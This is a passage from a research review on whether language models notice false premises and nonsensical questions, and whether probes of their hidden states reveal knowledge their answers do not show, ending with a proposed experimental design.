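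However, a cut-off can only help if the ranking is good, and the ranking is poor for false premises in real questions. On the CREPE questions, Wagner's best AUROC from asking models directly was 0.67. By the formula above, an ideal cut-off would be right about 62% of the time. With the best direction in the hidden states, which had an AUROC of 0.78, it would be right about 71% of the time. Bias may hide a model's ability to judge a short logical argument, but it cannot be the main problem where the output barely ranks faulty questions above sound ones.

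Larger models also had less bias to correct. Qwen3 4B had an average margin near zero and answered 93.2% of the logic questions correctly. Qwen3 8B scored only 84.8%, mostly because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe on the small model still reached 0.817, which suggests that part of the signal reflected how implausible many invalid conclusions sounded rather than whether they followed logically. For conclusions that swapped who did what, the probe's score fell from 0.915 with the premises to 0.592 without them, so in those cases the model did compare the conclusion with the premises.

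### Answering before checking

A model that could correctly judge whether a question makes sense may never do so because the user only asked for an answer. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected more than 15,000 faulty science questions from students and tested models on 1,000 of them. Each model received every question with a plain request to answer it, with a hint to explain any issue that prevented an answer, and with a direct request to say whether the question had such an issue. The table gives the share of questions in which the model recognised the fault.

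| Model | Plain request | With a hint | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

Ahn and colleagues call the difference between the first and last columns the know-act gap. Its size is hard to interpret because all 1,000 questions were faulty. A model that claimed to find a fault in every question would score 100% in the last column, even if it couldn't tell faulty questions from sound ones. This is a realistic possibility, since Qwen2.5 7B objected to sound questions about as often as to faulty ones when Wagner told it to look for false premises.

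Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, found that three models were much better at judging whether a reply had accepted a false assumption than at rejecting the assumption themselves. They point out that rejecting an assumption takes more steps, because a model has to detect it, decide to challenge it and word the correction. But the comparison is also uneven because the judging prompt stated the false assumption outright, so the judge didn't have to detect it.

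Ahn and colleagues read 646 pairs of replies in which GPT-4 identified a fault when asked about it but otherwise went along with it. In about 35% of the pairs, it did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In one question, Jake holds 561 of the 543 club cards in play and then returns 111, and GPT-4 calculated that 93 remained. In about 25%, it answered only the part of the question that made sense. When a question stated that quenching and tempering are the same and asked how enthalpy applies to metallurgy, it explained enthalpy without correcting the false statement. In about 12%, it seemed to favor a helpful-looking reply over none. These categories don't show how the model produced the replies.

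Ahn and colleagues blame the way a model writes. It chooses one token after another, and no separate step decides whether to answer or to object. Their remedy adds such a step. They trained Qwen2.5 72B to begin each reply with a marker for either diagnosing the question or answering it, using examples that the same model had written under the plain and the direct request. Their training objective for one reply is

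$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{marker}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_i,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th of the $N$ tokens after the marker. In a usual average over all tokens, the marker of a 200-token reply would count for one part in 201. Here it counts as much as the other 200 together.

After this training, Qwen recognised 67.8% of the faults in response to a plain request, up from 10.8%. Its score on a set of hard, sound science questions hardly changed (33.9%, from 34.2%), so it had not started rejecting everything. But the marker only weakly predicted what the model did next. In a version trained on GPT-4's outputs, the model marked 54% of the faulty questions and about 20% of the sound science questions for diagnosis, then answered all of those sound questions normally. It also diagnosed more than half of the faulty questions that it had marked for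 answering. Training on examples of objections may therefore have helped more than the explicit decision did.

Reasoning traces give better evidence that models fail to act on faults they have found, because models can mention a fault there without being asked about it. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, mentioned the contradiction about Mariah's yarn in its reasoning and then left it out of its answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li et al., 2026) measured how often this happens with questions that lack a necessary detail, using a language model to check whether each reasoning trace mentioned the missing information. Qwen3 30B declined 21.1% of such questions at first. After training that rewarded the right choice, it noticed the missing information in 77.8% and declined 63.6%.

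Assuming the model never declined a question without noticing the gap, it missed the gap in 22.2% of questions, and noticed it but answered anyway in 14.2%. The corresponding figures for a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 are 35.3% and 12.0%. Both models had trouble acting on gaps they detected, but more of their errors came from failing to detect the gap.

Gu and colleagues then trained the models to write a verdict on whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it was not. After this training, the models declined nearly 100% of the questions they had noticed were faulty. This is partly because the training rewarded replies that matched the verdict. The training also penalised declining sound questions, an error that Ahn and colleagues' test of faulty questions could not measure.

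### Missing and invented premises

Prompting a model to decide how to handle a question before responding can make it perform worse. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, told Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This was one prompt on one small model, but it shows that the value of an explicit decision depends on how well the model judges the question.

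Madiraju's main experiment suggests what that judgement responds to. It used school mathematics problems that lacked information needed for the final question, such as the price of Jones's items. Each final question began with a fact not given in the problem. In one version the fact was useless, for example that Jones was born in Ohio, and in the other it supplied a number, for example that Jones sells each item for $3.

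Given the useless fact, a model replied that the problem contained no financial information and the total could not be determined. Given the invented price, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42. The table gives the results for 150 problems in which the invented fact was about a person in the problem. The two measures overlap because a reply can point out the gap and still answer.

| Model | Said it was unanswerable, useless fact | Said it was unanswerable, usable number | Gave an answer, useless fact | Gave an answer, usable number |
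|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

All four models objected less often and answered more often when they had a number to use. Madiraju concludes that models check whether they have enough to calculate with, not whether the problem supports the calculation. This would also help explain the failures with professional jargon, because a question about the half-life of an audit trail gives a model plenty of material for an answer. The exact rates are uncertain because programs scored the replies by looking for set phrases, and Madiraju checked only 40 by hand.

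The experiment can't show that the models made a mistake, as Madiraju acknowledges. The prompt didn't include an instruction to use only the facts in the problem. Someone who says "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" may want to know what follows from that price, in which case $42 is the right answer.

### Going along as cooperation

People often adopt each other's assumptions in conversation, which philosophers call accommodation. For example, "All Fred's children are asleep" requires the assumption that Fred has children. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis argues that if a listener didn't already know this, it becomes a shared assumption once the sentence is said, "provided that nobody objects". The listener need not believe it, since Lewis allows people to take something for granted merely for the sake of argument.

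Readers of fiction have to accept impossible premises, such as a talking diamond that eats erasers, and a model that interrupted such a story to object would be a poor storyteller. Models also learn from text in which people rarely challenge each other's assumptions, so they could have learned to go along with nonsense even when they detect it.

Accommodation has limits, though. *Lewis*, a set of MIT lecture notes on the paper, raises the question of whether people who would fill a gap this way would also give up an existing belief. Inventing a price for Jones's goods fills a gap, whereas a question about when Napoleon landed on the Moon conflicts with what the listener knows. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of political questions with false assumptions built in, argues that silent accommodation is the wrong response to such questions because it lets misinformation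 become part of what both sides take for granted.

It is also hard to tell cooperation from confusion in people. *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?* (Waterman, Blades and Spencer, 2001) discusses a 1980 study in which young children tended to answer that question without querying it. A child who picks the jumper might be playing along with the adult or might not know that the question is faulty. According to *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026), models that should have declined to answer instead answer a different question from the one the user asked. For a false premise, this could mean treating the premise as real or silently correcting it, so the description fits both a cooperative model and a confused one.

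Some of the errors left after Ahn and colleagues' training show the same ambiguity. When the model was told that someone had −2 moles of magnesium and was asked for a chemical name, it ignored the minus sign. It also ignored the minus signs on the weights of gears that a robot arm was to lift. A helpful person might do the same, assuming the minus signs were typos. But when two grades were in the ratio −1:1 and one was 60, the model answered −60, which no sensible reading of the question supports.

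The two explanations make different predictions, and researchers could test them by changing the circumstances while keeping the false premise the same:

- A cooperative model should object to "When did Napoleon land on the Moon?" but answer when the user has introduced the landing as part of a novel. Its hidden states should mark the premise as false in both cases. If it goes along equally readily with both, it is not adjusting to what the user wants.
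- It should become stricter when the user says that answers must rest only on the source. Madiraju names this, along with premises that the problem contradicts outright, as the most important controls to add next. It should also be more willing to accept a premise from a user who is entitled to make one up than from a document that it has retrieved.
- It should remember where the premise came from. After answering $42, it should be able to say that the price was in the question and not in the problem.

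The reasoning model o4-mini reported few of the contradictions in mathematics problems unprompted but most of them when told to check, as expected if it goes along with flawed problems by default but can stop. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B fit this prediction less well, because they also objected to many sound questions when instructed to challenge false assumptions.

On questions about a passage, the models Madiraju tested sometimes introduced an invented premise with the words "The passage states", which would be unnecessary if they were only supposing it was true. In another test, Madiraju changed a number in the middle of a worked solution so that it contradicted the problem. Gemma 4 E2B pointed out the error only 34% of the time. When the change came late in the solution, the model reached the right answer in 34.5% of cases, compared with 97.9% when the number was missing. Cooperation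 is a poor explanation for this result, because the problem itself showed that the number was wrong.

The cooperative reading is harder to apply to the questions from CREPE. The people who asked them wanted to understand something and were sincerely mistaken, so they weren't asking anyone to accept a premise for the sake of argument. A cooperative expert would have told the person who asked how power plants store current that power plants don't store it.

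## Whether probes reveal knowledge that answers do not show

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of the information it appears to find in a model may come from its own training. Researchers who explain why a signal fails to reach the answer assume that the signal is the model's own information about the fault. The debate over whether probes find or supply such information has mostly concerned factual questions, where the claim that models have knowledge their answers do not show is defined precisely enough to test.

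### The evidence for hidden knowledge

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions in free text and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was right. The probes worked best on the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On quiz questions, the probe on those tokens in Mistral 7B reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score computed from the model's logits and 0.74 for asking the model whether its answer was true. For Llama 3 8B, the probe's lead over the logits was smaller, 0.83 against 0.79.

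They also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose on all three tasks tested, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions. These largest gains are less impressive than they look, because one of these groups consists of questions that a model mostly answers with the same wrong answer but gets right at least once. A majority vote fails on these questions almost by definition, so any other way of choosing can only do better.

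Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the claim a formal definition. Take a question $q$, the correct answers to it and a set of plausible wrong ones. For any score $S$, a model's knowledge of the answer is

$$K_q(S) = \frac{\text{number of (correct, wrong) pairs in which } S \text{ ranks the correct answer higher}}{\text{number of such pairs}},$$

which is an AUROC computed within a single question. A score is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it also uses hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks answers better than every external score does.

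Their example is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 in question is a bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is right | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
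| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but it gives both correct answers a probability below 0.5, so it would have rejected them if used to judge each answer as right or wrong. Hidden knowledge in this sense is an ability to compare answers, like the ability to rank the two sentences in a minimal pair.

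Over about 1,700 questions, with 1,000 sampled answers to each, the probe's average $K$ exceeded that of the best external score in every model and for every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. It ranged from 14% in Llama 3 8B to 57% in Gemma 2 9B, and a smaller test on Qwen3 32B gave 12.5%. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues kept the people, books and companies in the training questions out of the test questions, so the probe could not simply have learned the facts.

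In practice, using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy only slightly, from 22.3% when choosing the most probable answer to 23.7%. The size of the gap also depends on which external scores researchers try. Llama's gap was small mainly because asking it whether an answer was true worked well, so a better prompt might shrink the gaps in the other models too.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) test a case closer to incoherent input, because the error is in the text that the model reads. They replaced an earlier answer in a chain of arithmetic steps with a wrong one, such as one too high by 1, and let the model continue. In five variants of small open models, a linear probe separated corrupted from clean contexts with an AUROC above 0.98. The models almost never hedged. When asked for their confidence, they gave values at the two ends of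 the scale, and their high-confidence answers were wrong about as often as their low-confidence ones.

The same probes did no better than chance (0.47 to 0.53) at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong. When the model rewrote the corrupted step, the probe flagged only 32–39% of cases instead of nearly all, but the final answers did not improve. Goel and colleagues therefore claim only that the corruption is decodable.

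It is also doubtful that the probes detected the arithmetic error itself. Most of the signal at the last token appeared in the first layer, and one layer of attention can copy cues such as digits and units from the altered answer but probably can't redo the sum. Goel and colleagues take the probes' score of exactly 0.5 on the embeddings as a sign that the signal comes from computation and not from the tokens themselves. The last token is the same in both contexts, though, so its embedding would give that score in either case. However, probes trained on four kinds of error detected the remaining kind with an AUROC above 0.91, so any cue they relied on must be common to several kinds.

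### What a probe can learn by itself

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in 2019 called a control task. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, and memorisation could explain most of its success.

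A test of nonsense is badly built if each noun always has the same label, as may be the case in the sentences about bakers and sunlight. Such a test has the same form as a control task, and a probe with access to the whole hidden state could just memorize each noun's label.

A probe trained on labelled examples also has an advantage over a model that answers without them. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 XL on the labelled answers and compared it with a probe on the original model. The trained model was 6.9 and 4.0 points more accurate on two sets of questions, and the probe was 1.7 points more accurate on the third. A fair comparison therefore also trains a classifier on the model's outputs, as Wagner did for questions with false premises, and measures what the hidden states add.

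On factual questions, probes of a model's hidden states often add little to other ways of predicting whether its answer is right. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to a combined set of output signals raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.004 on one task, where the outputs alone were already close to perfect, and by 0.029 to 0.060 on multiple-choice questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states predicted correct answers at most about 3 points better than features of the prompt such as its category, a difference within the noise. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that hidden states from early in a model's reasoning add little once the baseline includes the question's difficulty, but still separate right from wrong answers to the same question. This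 fits the definition in *Inside-Out*, which also compares answers to the same question.

A much larger advantage for hidden states can reflect a weak baseline. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed a difference-of-means direction from 50 labelled questions. Selecting answers with this direction was up to 32 points more accurate than using the model's probabilities on science and general knowledge, and 38 to 52 points more accurate on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

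The comparison used only one output score, the average log-probability of each option's tokens. That score picked the right answer from four options on just 35–48% of the science questions, so it was a weak baseline. On TruthfulQA, the most probable answer is often a common misconception, so that is where a probe can improve most on probability.

*No Answer Needed* provides evidence on the other side, from models with up to 70 billion parameters, the largest in this debate. Probes that read only the question predicted whether the coming answer would be right, and did so better than the models' stated confidence and other baselines without access to hidden states. They also worked on kinds of knowledge question absent from their training data. By contrast, when Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one of ten quite different tasks and tested them on another, the probes rarely did better than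 the logits unless the two tasks called for similar skills.

### Uncertainty, recall and truth

A probe can be more accurate than a model's answers even when the model has no confident internal judgment that differs from its answer. Liu and colleagues examined how confident probes and answers were when they disagreed in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In most disagreements, the probe, the answer or both had low confidence. Typically, the model confidently gave a wrong answer while the probe assigned a probability near 50%. In these cases the probe did better because it was better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often it was right.

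Confident contradictions were common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about familiar things, and there the probe was often confidently wrong too. The models' own accuracy on CREAK was 50–51%, while the probes scored 63.5% and 71.0%. A model that always answered "true" or always answered "false" would also score about 50%, much as Qwen3 0.6B did when it answered "yes" to every logic problem. Liu and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would have changed the result.

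Probes of factual knowledge may mostly detect recall. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The association between Obama and Chicago would produce the correct answer if the sentence were about where he studied. To find such errors, they blocked later tokens from attending to the person's name. They counted an error as driven by an association if this changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer.

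In Llama 3 8B, probes separated errors driven by an association from correct answers with AUROCs of only 0.58–0.69, compared with 0.91–0.93 for other errors. The probability of the answer gave AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.86, respectively. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. Part of the similarity between association-driven errors and correct answers comes from how they selected these errors, which had to depend on the name as heavily as correct answers do. An AUROC of 0.69 is still above chance, so the hidden states carry some information about truth that the probabilities lack.

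If the same holds for faulty questions, probes should do well on invented names and poorly on questions that wrongly combine familiar, related things. Results so far lean that way. Even simple output confidence separated real from invented countries with an AUROC of 0.90 in Wagner's test, while no method got above 0.78 on sincere questions with false premises. "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" would be especially hard, because everything the model recalls about Moses fits the question's topic.

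### The outside-model baseline

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly might simply be measuring how hard the question is, which any model's hidden states could show. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by training probes on one model's hidden states to predict another model's success. They call the difference the premium gap:

$$\text{premium gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{best outside}}.$$

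The gap was close to zero on mathematics for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. On facts, it was close to zero for Llama and Qwen but not for Gemma.

But the two models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions, so an outside model's private information about its own success also predicts the other model's success. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions on which the two models differed. On those questions, a model's own hidden states predicted its success better than the outside model's did for facts, by about 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over layers, but not for mathematics. The results for Qwen3 32B were similar.

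The model's own probe has a real but very small advantage. The reported figures imply that it reached an AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, which is barely better than guessing. Part of its lead may also come from how the questions were selected. Whenever the other model succeeds on one of them, this model fails, which puts the outside probe at a disadvantage.

Probing another model's hidden states is a less useful baseline for nonsense, because a question is faulty regardless of which model reads it, whereas the correctness of an answer depends on the model that gave it. If a probe detects the fault as well from Gemma's hidden states as from Llama's, both models may have registered it. A more useful baseline is an outside model too weak to understand the question, which shows how much a classifier can get from topic and style, as RoBERTa did when it learned to spot false premises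 from the text alone. Researchers could also use hidden states to predict which faulty questions Llama objects to. If Gemma's hidden states predicted this as well as Llama's own, the probe would be detecting how obvious the fault is rather than what leads Llama to object.

### Decodable but unused

Hidden states can contain information that plays no part in the output. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues altered a model's hidden states so that a linear classifier could no longer recover a property such as a word's part of speech, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy in decoding a property did not predict how much the model's predictions worsened when that property was removed.

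The closest result for faulty questions comes from Slobodkin and colleagues. When they erased information about answerability from Flan-UL2, the model became worse at identifying unanswerable questions, but also slightly worse at answering the others. An erasure test should therefore include erasing random directions for comparison and measuring the effect on sound inputs. If erasure has no effect, the test is not conclusive either, because the model may also hold the information in a form that a linear method does not remove.

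### A convincing experiment

The test for nonsense should use the same words in sound and faulty inputs. This can be done by crossing two requests:

| | "How do I translate ... into Greek?" | "How do I inflate ... to 30 psi?" |
|---|---|---|
| a poem | sound | faulty |
| a tyre | faulty | sound |

Every word occurs as often in the sound questions as in the faulty ones. If $e(\cdot)$ is the sum of a phrase's embeddings, both classes add up to

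$$e(\text{translate}\dots) + e(\text{inflate}\dots) + e(\text{a poem}) + e(\text{a tyre}),$$

so a difference-of-means direction computed from these sums is exactly zero. Any signal in later layers must come from how the words combine. The prompt should ask for help and not mention coherence, since Lee's probe may have picked up a judgement that the prompt had requested.

A third group of questions should be surprising but sensible, such as "How do I translate a parking ticket into Latin?" Researchers can choose them to match the faulty questions in average surprisal. The main result should be the AUROC for telling these two groups apart, because a detector that responds only to oddity would score 0.5.

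The baseline should include everything that the model's outputs offer: surprisal, the share of sampled replies that object, and the margin between "yes" and "no" when a separate prompt asks whether the question makes sense. A classifier should learn from these with the same labels as the probe. What counts is the gain from adding the hidden states,

$$\text{gain} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{outputs + hidden states}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outputs}},$$

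along with the same gain from a weaker outside model's hidden states.

The probe should then be tested on kinds of fault it has not seen, without retraining it or changing its cut-off. A probe trained on inflated poems should be tested separately on contradictions, false premises about familiar people, and jargon that stays on topic.

Finally, the experiment should remove the direction while the model answers, and compare the effect with that of removing random directions. It should measure the effect with $d'$, which reflects how well the model separates false premises from sound questions, because the number of objections also depends on how readily the model objects. When told to challenge false assumptions, Llama 3.1 8B contested 74% of false premises and 57% of sound questions, a $d'$ of 0.47. Suppose that removing a direction lowered these rates to 40% and 24%. The $d'$ would still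 be about 0.45, so the direction would control how readily the model objects but not how well it detects faults. If both rates became 40%, $d'$ would be zero, and the model would no longer distinguish the two kinds of question.

The table shows which of these requirements each of the main studies of faulty inputs met. "Partly" means that a study met a requirement for only some of its material or without an important control.

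| Study | Same words | Surprising but sensible controls | Output baseline | Outside model | New kinds of fault | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Lee | partly | no | partly | no | no | no |
| Lepori and colleagues | partly | yes | yes | no | yes | partly |
| De Langis and colleagues | partly | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Takmaz and colleagues | yes | no | partly | no | no | partly |
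| Wagner | partly | no | yes | no | partly | no |
| Du and Hu | partly | partly | no | no | partly | yes |
| Villuri and colleagues | partly | no | yes | no | partly | no |

The outside-model column is empty, although Wagner's word-counting classifier serves part of the same purpose. Takmaz and colleagues provide the strictest test of wording. Their stories about Megan include a coherent and an incoherent version made of exactly the same words, and their probe tended to confuse these two versions.

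Lepori and colleagues met the most requirements, but they steered what models write rather than how they respond to a faulty input, and they did not compare against random directions. Du and Hu made that comparison for mathematics and code, but did not measure how well the models' output probabilities already separated possible from impossible prompts. So no study has shown, for the same model and the same faults, both that the hidden states contain more information than the outputs and that the model uses the extra information. Researchers could combine the two designs using existing methods. They could remove the direction between improbable and inconceivable events from Gemma 2 9B while it answers questions about translating tyres, and see whether its $d'$ falls.
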